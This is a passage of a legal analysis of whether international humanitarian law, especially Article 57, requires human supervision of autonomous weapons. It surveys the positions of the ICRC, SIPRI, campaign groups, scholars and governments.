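The fallback weakens any claim that every autonomous weapon must have a supervisor, because under that rule there would be no unsupervised weapons for it to cover. A manufacturer might treat supervision and the fallback as equal options and conclude that it may leave out the radio if it fits a self-destruct charge.

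Part VI(C) can be read that way because its fallback covers weapons that "do not allow" intervention, whatever the reason. The ICRC's treaty proposals at the end of the same paper are stricter, and apply the fallback only if supervision and intervention are not feasible.

The stricter version makes more sense because the two safeguards prevent different harms. Self-destruction limits how long a weapon remains dangerous. This protects a farmer who might later come across an unexploded munition in a field, but not the people in the flats if the munition strikes the radar after twenty minutes. In the invented example above, self-destruction would prevent none of the 12 expected casualties from unsupervised attacks if every strike came before the timer ran out.

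The ICRC's position on technical features also rules out the manufacturer's reading of attackers' duties. If self-deactivation alone does not satisfy the duty of precaution, an attacker with a self-destructing munition must still consider whether a supervised one is available. The fallback is therefore a minimum standard for weapons that nobody can stop, and it does not excuse an attacker from choosing a supervised weapon instead.

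### How the ICRC's position developed

In 2019, the ICRC based its case for supervision on safety engineering. Its technical study followed a June 2018 meeting with independent experts in autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics, and called supervision an "absolute minimum". The ICRC pointed out that civilian autonomous machines whose failure could kill people generally have an override, in effect "a big red button". California's rules for testing self-driving cars with a driver required the driver to be driving or ready to take over immediately. The ICRC concluded that standards of human control for weapons should be at least as strict.

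The 2019 study also contains an early form of the fallback. The ICRC recommended built-in fail-safes for situations where human intervention is impossible or unsafe, but warned that even an immediate stop can be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car halts on a busy motorway. These are good reasons to design weapons carefully, but they are not an interpretation of Article 57, and a weapon can fall short of civilian safety practice without its user breaking the law.

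The legal argument came a year later, in a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is based partly on a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm. Its authors wrote in their own names, so their conclusions are not official ICRC positions. They start from the assumptions a user makes when activating a weapon, for example that no civilians are near the likely targets. If there is a clear risk that events will invalidate these assumptions, they argue, the user must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene. They conclude that IHL seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments.

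Boulanin, Davison and colleagues allow a narrow exception for weapons that attack objects, which might not need supervision if limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings make the user sufficiently certain that the weapon puts no protected people or objects at risk. They also accept that the need for supervision can vary during a mission. A munition may need less supervision while flying to the target area than when it is armed and searching. If the enemy might jam the link, they want the user to plan for that with other controls, such as limits on the type of target or a fail-safe mechanism.

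The Red Cross and campaign groups value supervision mainly because it makes up for the weapon's unpredictability. A user who cannot foresee and limit a weapon's effects may be unable to attack lawfully at all. Even if supervision is impracticable, such a user must find another way to limit the effects or not attack. By contrast, under the Article 57 duty of precaution, an attacker may leave out supervision that is not feasible. But that duty also covers attacks whose effects the user can foresee well enough, since the attacker must still minimise the remaining harm.

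If jamming blocked the video from the munition hunting the radar and feasibility were the only issue, the attacker could launch it unsupervised. Under the 2020 study's reasoning, the attacker would first have to shrink the search area, shorten the search or find another way to be reasonably certain of what the munition would do. Both arguments are based on existing IHL, and an attack has to meet the requirements of both.

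The ICRC had called for international limits since 2015 without specifying whether they should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In May 2021 it recommended binding rules. The ICRC (2021) urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, it wanted states to limit targets, duration, area and situations of use, and to require effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. It warned that, as weapons search larger areas for longer, users may not recognise changes that call for suspending an attack, or may be unable to intervene in time.

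In the same document, the ICRC answered the claim that autonomous weapons will comply with the law better than humans do. It argued that the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using them against targets they do not specifically choose. The comparison of weapons in part VI(C) is similar, since it depends on what the attacker could have achieved by other means.

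The ICRC's 2021 supervision requirement had no exception for cases where supervision was not feasible. By 2024, the ICRC was proposing supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction as the fallback. The 2021 document was a list of recommendations, while the later one was meant to help states draft a treaty, so the ICRC may have been adding detail rather than weakening its position. Either way, feasibility is now the main qualification on its proposed supervision rule, as it is on the duty to take precautions.

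### Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

Human Rights Watch belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* argued against these weapons largely on the basis of distinction, proportionality and public conscience. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues quote the report's statement that, for many people, the thought of machines making life-and-death decisions "shocks the conscience". This ethical claim is connected to law by the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

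Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* treated a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. The same test suits Article 57, because supervision cannot protect civilians if the operator has no realistic chance to intervene. But Human Rights Watch used the test to identify weapons that states should ban, not to work out which precautions an attacker must take.

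In 2019, Stop Killer Robots published a list of elements for a treaty, including a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The ability to intervene after activation was one component of that control, alongside others such as limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration. The campaign did not regard any single component as sufficient. It thus supports supervision as part of a future treaty, on moral as well as legal grounds.

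That proposal would work differently from Article 57 when supervision is impossible. Under a general obligation to maintain meaningful control, losing the video link to jamming would be a reason not to use the weapon at all, unless other controls were enough.

The value of supervision also depends on the ethical argument. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues distinguish concern about the results of an attack from concern about how someone decides to use force. A person concerned with results wants supervision when it reduces harm, which is similar to the reasoning under Article 57. A person concerned with the decision may find supervision inadequate even when it reduces harm, because the weapon can kill without anyone deciding on that particular strike. On a strict version of this view, a human must reason about every use of force, which would rule out most autonomous weapons.

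Supervision does preserve the chance to show mercy, which matters to the second group. An operator who sees exhausted soldiers resting beside a radar may decide not to kill them, even if the strike would be lawful. According to the 2020 study, an autonomous weapon removes this discretion unless a supervisor has the time and means to override it. The precautions in Article 57 protect civilians, so they give the attacker no reason to keep an operator for the soldiers' sake.

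### SIPRI's two readings of the law

SIPRI's later legal work takes a less definite position than its joint study with the ICRC. In 2021, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac concluded that IHL contains no general answer to what type and degree of human-machine interaction it requires. They traced part of the disagreement to two views of IHL's purpose. On one view, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of humans and machines as long as the effects are lawful. On the other, the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations and judgments.

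Only the general requirement of human judgment depends on the second view. The conditional argument holds without it, because an operator who would prevent civilian deaths improves the effects of the attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac do not choose between the two views. They recommend that states explain what they think the law requires, permits and prohibits, and whether they want human involvement only to limit unlawful effects or also to preserve human agency.

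### Existing law and the proposed treaty

The ICRC moves between existing law and proposed law within a few paragraphs. The table separates them, using its position paper.

| Subject | What the ICRC presents as existing law | What the ICRC wants in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of weapon | The attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows human intervention | The duty of precaution continues to apply alongside the new rules |
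| Supervision and deactivation | Weapons need a design that allows both, so that users can cancel or suspend attacks | Users must be able to do both, to the maximum extent feasible |
| Weapons that nobody can stop | They must have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup | The same safeguard, where supervision and intervention are not feasible |
| Civilians nearby | Users must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful | States allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |

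The middle two rows are the least certain. The ICRC states both requirements in its analysis of existing law, but it cites only the rule on cancelling attacks for the first and no rule for the second. Under the last row, states would allow autonomous weapons only in places without civilians, and the operator's main task would be to check that no civilians had entered. Existing law sometimes allows an attacker to use such a weapon near civilians, where the operator has more to do.

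In its 2024 submission, the ICRC accepted that the obligations to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects do not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon at every stage. They require control over its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Supervision is one way to achieve that, and limiting the weapon to a short search in an empty area may be another.

A state that opposes a duty to supervise can argue that the ICRC, by campaigning for a treaty, appears to concede that the duty does not yet exist. If Article 57 already required supervision wherever it was feasible and useful, a treaty requiring it "to the maximum extent feasible" would seem unnecessary.

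The ICRC replies that existing IHL strictly constrains autonomous weapons but does not answer every question about them, and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. In its view, a treaty would codify a common understanding, give developers and users legal certainty, and add to existing law without replacing it. The ICRC warned in 2021 and 2024 that, without new rules, the way armed forces design and use these weapons may erode the protection people have now.

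States often write obligations they already have into new treaties. This is a good answer to the claim that the ICRC, by calling for a new treaty, has conceded that Article 57 does not already require supervision. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC suggested that the treaty could restate the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to take all feasible precautions, both of which are already law. The treaty would also change the law, however Article 57 is read. Its supervision rule would apply without proof that an operator would reduce the harm in a particular attack, and the treaty would also apply to non-state armed groups fighting on the territory of a party.

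However, the reply shows only that a present duty is compatible with the call for a treaty, not that the duty exists. The disagreement among states also counts against regarding the duty as settled, because lawyers interpreting a treaty give weight to later practice when it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons, but this gives the duty little support. In 2021 the ICRC attributed the limits on current use to humanitarian, legal, ethical and operational reasons together, so the practice does not show that states feel legally bound to supervise.

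The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because much of it is about whether the law always requires human supervision in real time. A government can deny that it does, as Germany has, and still accept that an attacker should use a working video link when an operator is free and the target is a radar beside a block of flats.

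## Legal scholarship on whether every attack needs human judgment

Some lawyers and campaigners hold that IHL requires a person to judge every attack, however accurate the weapon is and however few civilians are nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, find no such rule in *Out of the Loop* (2013). But they accept that an attacker must sometimes use a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one, and this concession matters more for Article 57 than the general dispute does.

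### Control over individual attacks

Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, he wanted control "over individual attacks", including adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. The center complains that the organisation said little afterwards about whether international law already requires this control or whether it would be a new requirement.

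Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, try to derive a requirement for human judgment in every attack from Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Parties to a conflict fight through people, and the law is written for people, so Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters wanted humans to judge each attack themselves. A general who approves a campaign does not know enough about each place and moment to do this. They conclude that the judgment has to be made at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not start another attack unless a human orders it to.

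The drafters probably assumed that people would make these judgments, but that assumption does not prohibit making them another way. Jensen quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's human-centred approach a product of its history that lawyers may adapt.

The argument also depends on how much counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes concede that an attack can include several strikes on several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time these may be. If forty munitions searching a valley for an hour make up one attack, a single order covers them all. They fear that autonomy will encourage armed forces to stretch the term until the commander knows almost nothing about the individual strikes. They therefore insist on human control to keep an "attack" small. This is a sensible policy, but as an interpretation it is circular, because they use what counts as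 one attack to show how often a human must judge, and then use the need for human judgment to decide what counts as one attack.

A year later, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called existing law insufficient and asked states to adopt a new obligation, so it is better evidence of what campaigners want than of what Article 57 already requires. The paper also suggests that officials who review new weapons ask how long the weapon operates, what it reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings after activation. The answers affect one another. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter search.

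Control over individual attacks does not always require an operator to watch the weapon. Roff and Moyes want some means of timely intervention, but for weapons that act faster than people can, they would let another system or process intervene instead of a person.

### Whether a power to veto is enough

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) demands stricter human control. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, its chair, Sharkey, ranks five levels of control. At the highest, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. Sharkey would accept this if the human has the time and attention to deliberate. He rejects the three lower levels, at which the human only approves the program's choice, has a limited time to veto it, or plays no part.

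Sharkey bases this on the psychology of reasoning. People under time pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, so they suppress doubt and invent a coherent story from whatever they can see. An operator may mistake men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles, or think a man firing a gun is hostile because they haven't noticed the wolf that is after his goats. Automatic thinking also encourages automation bias.

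Sharkey adds a legal objection to the veto. If the operator is unsure and does nothing, the attack goes ahead. He argues that this undermines the IHL presumptions that protect civilians. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, for instance, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

If Sharkey is right, the supervision that the conditional argument would preserve falls short of what the law demands, and an attacker who supervises a Mini Harpy still breaks the law. But Sharkey sets a minimum standard for lawful control, and supervision that falls below it still counts as a feasible precaution under Article 57 if it would spare civilians and nothing better is practicable.

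### Judgment before activation

The ICRC also requires human judgment, but not necessarily while the weapon is searching. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says that the rules on attacks require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that the design and use of artificial intelligence must enable combatants to make these judgements. This is a form of the general requirement because it exempts no attack. It is compatible with autonomous weapons because, in the ICRC's view, the user makes the judgment before activating the weapon.

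The judgment is specific to a context only if the user knows enough about where the weapon will search, what it may find there and how long it will search. Someone who sends a munition over a stretch of desert for twenty minutes may know enough, but someone who sends it over a province for nine hours probably does not. On this view, supervision is a way to check whether the judgment still holds, not part of the judgment itself, so a human can properly judge an attack without supervising it.

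Schmitt and Thurnher describe how a person could judge an attack before launch by turning the legal assessment into limits that software can apply. A weapon that hunts tanks might carry a maximum number of civilian casualties for each tank, and Schmitt and Thurnher think one would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the weapon calculates that a strike would exceed the limit, it breaks off or signals an operator for guidance. The commander must decide whether the limit suits the situation, since destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops has more military value than destroying one far from the front. With some weapons, the commander could change the limit after launch, for example if a report shows that displaced civilians have entered the area.

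Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the longer the time since the last human input, the greater the risk of results the commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon. For example, a commander may have set the weapon's limits based on when people usually move around the area, and their habits may since have changed. A radio link helps because it lets the commander update the limits. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a commander who expects jamming should recognise that launch is probably the last chance to exercise judgment, but they do not argue for a duty to keep a link.

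### What the critics of a general requirement accept

In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, a human still judges every launch. They expect people to keep making the subjective decisions the law requires unless artificial intelligence changes fundamentally, but this is a prediction about technology, not a legal rule. Jensen denies that the law requires a human at all and wants to hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best that humans could manage.

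He supports this with a case from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a position in weather too poor to see it. The pilot relies on the targeting staff who checked the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and never gathers intelligence or analyzes the law. If this is lawful, the person who releases a weapon need not judge the target personally. But other people had selected and checked that position. With a loitering munition, nobody has checked the particular radar it will hit, so Ekelhof's case does not show that an attack may go ahead when no human has assessed its actual target.

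Jensen also quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that human control is not "an end in itself". In the same speech, Ney said it could be a "useful means" of protecting civilians and applying the other rules on attacks. That is enough to support the conditional argument, because under that argument an operator is valuable only for the harm the operator prevents.

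In an article opposing a ban on autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher go further. They say that using an autonomous weapon would be "forbidden as a matter of law" if it would probably cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, and if using the human-controlled weapon would neither lower the chance of success nor put its operator at significant risk. They draw this from the duty to choose means of attack with care, which they call the key to the whole controversy. They therefore side with Quéguiner in the older dispute over precision bombs.

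Their rule covers a choice between two weapons, while an attacker with a Mini Harpy chooses whether to use an operator with the same weapon, but the difference seems minor. They say a supervised weapon differs from a fully autonomous one only in that a human monitors it carefully and can override it. An attacker who removes the operator has therefore, in effect, chosen a fully autonomous weapon. They also say that the duty to verify targets requires full use of any sensors that make identification more reliable. If sending a drone ahead to locate enemy forces is feasible and would measurably help, the attacker may not use the autonomous weapon without it. An operator's video feed serves much the same purpose as the drone.

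The condition about success causes more difficulty because, taken literally, it releases the attacker whenever supervision lowers the chance of success at all. In the invented example, the supervisor with a perfect link prevented three fifths of the civilian harm but wrongly aborted 5 percent of the proper strikes, so the literal rule would not require the supervisor. Schmitt and Thurnher probably do not mean it so strictly, because they describe feasibility as a question of reasonableness and admit that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity". An attacker must accept extra risk if a reasonable attacker in the same position would. But using the reconnaissance drone is not feasible if the danger to it outweighs the benefit of better identification, or if it is needed for more valuable targets elsewhere.

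Jensen's reading of Article 57 allows for a duty to supervise autonomous attacks, but he gives no case in which a commander would have that duty.

### Enough control to meet one's own duties

McFarland (2022), in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, takes a position between a rule for every attack and no rule at all. He agrees that IHL does not specify a type or degree of human intervention, but argues that people must keep the practical ability to fulfil the duties it already places on them. They therefore need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change.

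Under McFarland's principle, those who have a duty must not give up the means of performing it. This closes a gap in Britain's declaration, which would otherwise let an attacker leave the radio out of a weapon and then claim that human supervision was not feasible.

It does not settle which duties continue after launch. If the duty to cancel ends at launch, as Jensen believes, the commander does not need to keep a link to the weapon to fulfill that duty. McFarland acknowledges that some loss of control is accepted in practice, for example over missiles and mines.

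He treats the question of how much control is enough as one of risk management. Once the weapon operates by itself, the responsible person watches for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and responds to them. Some risks are specific to autonomous weapons. Complex software may behave unexpectedly, an automated system may fail in conditions its developers did not plan for, and a failure may continue if nobody can intervene.

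For the munition hunting a truck-mounted radar, the main risk might be that the truck drives into a town. Supervision by an operator reduces that risk, and so does limiting the munition to a ten-minute search of an area too far from any town for the truck to reach one in that time. Under McFarland's approach, an attacker may therefore not need to supervise the attack where other limits keep the risk low.

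He asks people to manage the risk of breaking the law, which is not quite the same as the risk to civilians. An attacker confident that no strike would be indiscriminate or excessive might conclude that the risk was under control and overlook the duty to minimise lesser harm that an operator could practicably prevent.

### Control that varies with the weapon and the setting

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) give humans three roles in every use of a weapon. The human must act as a fail-safe when the machine errs, be someone a court can hold responsible for a war crime, and be the moral agent behind decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Only the first role has much to do with precautions. The other two come from criminal law and human dignity, so they still apply when having an operator wouldn't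 save anyone.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules under which the degree of human control depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, but would let states agree on exceptions that he would reject.

| Level of control | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| Human selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
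| Program suggests targets, human chooses | Acceptable with time to deliberate | Default |
| Program selects, human must approve | Unacceptable | By agreed exception, such as for targets that humans chose during planning |
| Program attacks unless a human vetoes | Unacceptable | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons that target objects |
| No human involvement after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless tight limits on area and time make each decision traceable to a human |

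The exception for vetoes covers systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, but it would not cover the Mini Harpy, because that munition is used for attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat loitering as a reason for more control, and worry that the enemy may move a radar from an empty area to one near a school or hospital. Under their default, an operator would have to choose each radar, and the power to stop the dive would not be enough.

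Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise sufficient control at the planning stage, because conditions may change while the weapon loiters. The state would still owe civilians a duty of care, but its personnel could no longer influence what happened to those civilians. McFarland makes a similar point, but Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a much stricter rule from it.

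They propose their default for a treaty or for national weapons reviews, and do not claim that it already binds states. Under the default, a human must choose the target unless an agreed exception covers the use, so the burden falls on whoever wants less control. Under Article 57 as it stands, by contrast, a person alleging a breach would normally have to show that more control was feasible and would have spared civilians.

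### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Amoroso and Tamburrini show why the conditional argument may hold even if a weapon identifies targets better than a person. Machines and humans make different kinds of mistakes, so a weapon that does better on average may still make an error that any operator would notice. They give the examples of image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those errors came from tests designed to fool the systems, and a current weapon might not repeat them, but the argument requires only that some machine errors differ from human ones.

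Suppose, hypothetically, that an autonomous weapon would make 10 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks, and that human operators choosing the targets themselves would make 30. A supervisor who caught half of the weapon's errors would still reduce them to 5. Whether Article 57 requires supervision therefore depends on the share of the weapon's errors that the supervisor would catch, and the supervisor's own record at choosing targets is weak evidence of that share. If the same things fool both the weapon and the supervisor, the share may be close to zero, and Article 57 would then not require supervision.

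In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue for human control even on the assumption that machines may follow IHL better than people do. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires a soldier to carry one out, so a human can decline to kill someone the law would let them kill. Their example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is George Orwell's decision in the Spanish Civil War not to shoot an enemy who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon would strike every target that met its criteria, so attacks that the law only permits might always be carried out.

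They rest the case more on choice than on compassion, partly because human emotions include anger and cruelty as well as pity. A supervisor who has only a veto fits their argument rather well, because he or she can spare people but cannot start an attack in anger. Shany and Shereshevsky count the ability to intervene during an engagement as meaningful human control, so they would accept the supervision that Sharkey rejects.

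One objection is that a human already makes the choice when a commander decides whether to launch. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the outcome should stay open until the end, so that neither side has to regard a death as fixed in advance. But firing an artillery shell also removes the choice, though for a much shorter time. The argument is also weaker for weapons that attack objects, because an operator may want to spare a radar's crew but has no reason for mercy when the radar is unattended.

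They acknowledge that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of choice, and that the argument would be somewhat weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes refrained from lawful attacks.

Within international humanitarian law, Shany and Shereshevsky look to the principle of humanity and the Martens clause, rather than Article 57, for a requirement that a human be able to stop every attack. They assume that a weapon could comply with the rules on precautions without direct human control, and concede that it is difficult to say existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. The precedent for their approach is discouraging, because important states and commentators largely rejected 2009 ICRC guidance that used humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky see more support in human rights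 law, which protects life and dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgment raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life, but its statement falls well short of such a requirement.

### The two claims compared

| | Conditional argument | General requirement of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Article 57, mainly the duty to choose means and methods with care | Disputed: an inference from Article 57, the principle of humanity, human rights law or a future treaty |
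| What triggers the duty | Supervision is practicable and would reduce expected civilian harm | Any attack |
| What defeats it | Either condition fails | No ordinary military reason, though Shany and Shereshevsky would yield to a dramatic reduction in suffering |
| Whether approval before activation suffices | Only if later supervision is impracticable or would spare nobody | Yes for the ICRC, if the user can assess every possible strike; no for Sharkey |
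| If the machine outperforms the human | The duty remains while a supervisor would still catch some of its errors | The duty remains |

These claims can require different things in the same case. Suppose a munition with a working video link searches for warships in an empty stretch of ocean. No civilians are at risk, so the conditional argument does not require anyone to watch, but Sharkey would still want a human to deliberate about each ship. Now suppose a commander carefully assesses a short search for a radar, and the radar then moves beside the flats. The commander may already have met a general requirement that accepts judgment before activation. The conditional argument may still require an operator, because one could practicably have seen the flats and stopped the attack.

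Schmitt and Thurnher accept the conditional argument but reject the general requirement for human judgment. A lawyer could also consistently take the opposite position. They might agree with Shany and Shereshevsky that a human must always be able to spare the target, and with Danielle Infeld that no rule obliges an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon. They would then require an operator to preserve human choice, but deny that Article 57 requires an operator as a precaution against civilian harm.

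## State objections about speed and communications

Governments that oppose a general rule of human control have not necessarily rejected supervision as a precaution. The United States has told the CCW expert group, where states discuss autonomous weapons, that control should not be "an end in itself", but also that the precautions users of these weapons must take may include monitoring them. Most state objections are strong against requiring a human decision in every attack, but much weaker against the argument that Article 57 requires supervision when it is feasible.

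### Monitoring as a precaution in United States papers

The United States, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), argued that talk of "human control" hides the real problem, which is making weapons do what their commanders intend. An operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. The United States proposed no duty to supervise, but it reported that its own policy requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions.

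The United States went further a year later in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). It discussed weapons that strike targets their user did not know of at activation, such as an active protection system, which shoots down incoming projectiles. It wrote that monitoring such a weapon and warning civilian air traffic could be important precautions, and that further feasible precautions would be important even when the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Armed forces have reduced the danger of mines with warnings, monitoring and self-deactivation, and the United States said they should consider these measures for new autonomous weapons that they use in a similar way.

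*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) omits the earlier comparison with mines. It says that feasible precautions "must be taken" in using weapons that select and engage targets autonomously, and that these "may include" monitoring the weapon's operation. In *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States include monitoring among the precautions whose feasibility commanders and planners need to assess. Eleven states submitted draft articles under the same title in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

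These papers concede the structure of the conditional argument, that users must take feasible precautions and that monitoring can be one of them, but not that monitoring is feasible in any particular attack. "Monitoring" may also not include the power to stop the weapon, since a crew that only records where it strikes is still monitoring it. But monitoring reduces the harm from a strike only if someone can act on what they see. Self-deactivation is a weaker concession, because a weapon can shut itself down without an operator.

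Article 57 does not bind the United States as a treaty rule, but the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions "in planning and conducting attacks". In one respect, this duty supports the case for supervision more than Article 57's clause on the choice of means and methods of attack does, because it covers the conduct of an attack as well as its planning.

### Where other governments stand

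The positions below come mainly from the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects governments' replies to the Secretary-General. Türkiye's position comes from a September 2026 statement. Ireland is included as an example of the states that want operators to keep the power to intervene.

| State | Party to Additional Protocol I | On a general rule of human control | On watching or stopping the weapon |
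|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Rejects a fixed level of human judgment | Lists monitoring as a possible precaution |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Wants "context-appropriate" human involvement | Co-sponsored the draft articles that list monitoring |
| Russia | Yes | Humans should have control, in a form each state chooses | An operator or higher-level control system should be able to deactivate the weapon |
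| India | No | Endorses the expert group's view that compliance with IHL needs control | Unclear |
| Israel | No | Denies that international law contains such a requirement | Control may help to carry out other legal duties |
| Türkiye | No | References to control set no standard beyond existing IHL | Denies a need for constant direct control in every phase |
| Ireland | Yes | Compliance with IHL requires full human control | Humans must be able to intervene, interrupt and deactivate |

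Although Russia opposes new rules, it lists continuous monitoring by the operator and emergency termination of the mission at the operator's command among the ways to minimise risk. But it presents these as good practice rather than duties under Article 57, and its "upper-level control system" need not be a person. Russia also wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to exclude ammunition. This might leave loitering munitions such as the Mini Harpy outside the discussion, although Article 57 would apply to attacks with them whatever the definition.

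India's reply endorses conclusions that the expert group reached in 2023. These call on states, when necessary, to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation, and to train its operators. The list does not include supervision after activation. No Indian statement could be found on whether an attacker must supervise a weapon when feasible.

Israel argues that concepts such as control and predictability may help people follow the rules of IHL but are not rules themselves. This is an argument against the general requirement of human judgment. The conditional argument also treats control as a means of following a rule, the duty to take precautions.

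Ireland's position is stricter than the conditional argument because it states no exception for cases where it is impracticable for operators to keep the power to intervene. Moldova cites Article 57 but asserts a general duty not to transfer to a machine the authority to use lethal force. The European Union says that those who plan, decide upon and carry out an attack must preserve people's ability to make the necessary legal judgments, but it does not say whether people must still have that ability after activation.

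At the opening of the expert group's last session on 31 August 2026, Brazil spoke for nearly forty states, including France, Germany and Pakistan. They stressed human judgment and control and wanted specific measures to put them into practice, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. Germany has denied that IHL necessarily requires real-time supervision, so its support is a reason not to read the statement as claiming that IHL already does. Algeria, speaking for the African states in the group, said that human judgment must precede and inform control, and that this needs measures covering a weapon's design, development and use.

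### Attacks that are too fast for a veto

The United States cites three defensive systems in its case for less human involvement: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot missile systems. They can hit incoming missiles and other projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The United States added in its 2024 reply that states have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy". With only seconds to act, a person who had to judge each incoming missile might let one through.

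The conditional argument requires human supervision only where it is feasible, and supervision is not feasible when nobody has time to intervene. The objection therefore defeats a rule that a human must judge every shot, but not the conditional argument.

The objection about speed also covers fewer attacks than it seems to. Unlike a requirement of approval, supervision does not delay an attack unless the operator intervenes. An operator who cannot veto a single shot may still be able to switch off the automatic mode. A ship's crew might see an airliner approaching several minutes before it came within range, which is enough time to suspend automatic fire even if the later decision to shoot would take less than a second. This may be why the United States recommended monitoring for an active protection system, one of the fastest types of autonomous weapon.

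Speed is a weak objection to supervision when the attacker chooses the time of the attack. A loitering munition may search for an hour, and by the earlier estimate, a Mini Harpy operator would have about 50 seconds to respond to a problem that became visible at five kilometres. Under the draft articles, which have six sponsors, the urgency of the situation is one factor in whether relying on an autonomous function is lawful. A parked radar creates urgency when it is guiding missiles towards friendly aircraft, but may create none when no aircraft are due for several hours.

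Autonomous technology may even give attackers more time. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, includes "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense" among its suggested benefits for civilians. Soldiers who send a machine ahead have less reason to shoot first, so they may be able to wait while an operator checks the target.

### Jammed links and exposed operators

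The enemy can jam a radio link or use its transmissions to find the operators. The enemy may even be able to take over the weapon through the link, and under one of the expert group's guiding principles, states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. No government statement found for this report relies on jamming to reject a duty to supervise, but governments may still consider the problem important.

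These dangers affect whether supervision is feasible, but they do not contradict the conditional argument. An attacker who expects heavy jamming may conclude that an operator would rarely see anything in time, and an attacker whose control station is within range of enemy artillery may reasonably keep it from transmitting.

Supervision can still be practicable in some attacks where jamming is possible. The attacker has to assess how likely the link is to fail in the particular attack and whether a simpler measure would keep it useful. The crew could place the antenna some distance from the operators. With a suitable radio, the munition could send video while the control station stayed silent until it had to send an abort command. A link that works for only part of the flight may still cover the most important minutes, when the munition has found a radar and is about to dive.

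The attacker must also decide what the munition should do without a link. According to the 2018 US paper, an attack on an authorised target can become "unintended" if the facts change after authorisation, for example because the parties have agreed a ceasefire. US policy therefore requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within the time that commanders and operators intend, or else break off or seek further input from an operator. A munition with no link cannot receive news of a ceasefire or further input, so if it runs out of time it must break off. A short time limit makes it less likely that the facts will change, but it does not help the people in the flats if the radar was beside them from the start.

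### Personnel and scale

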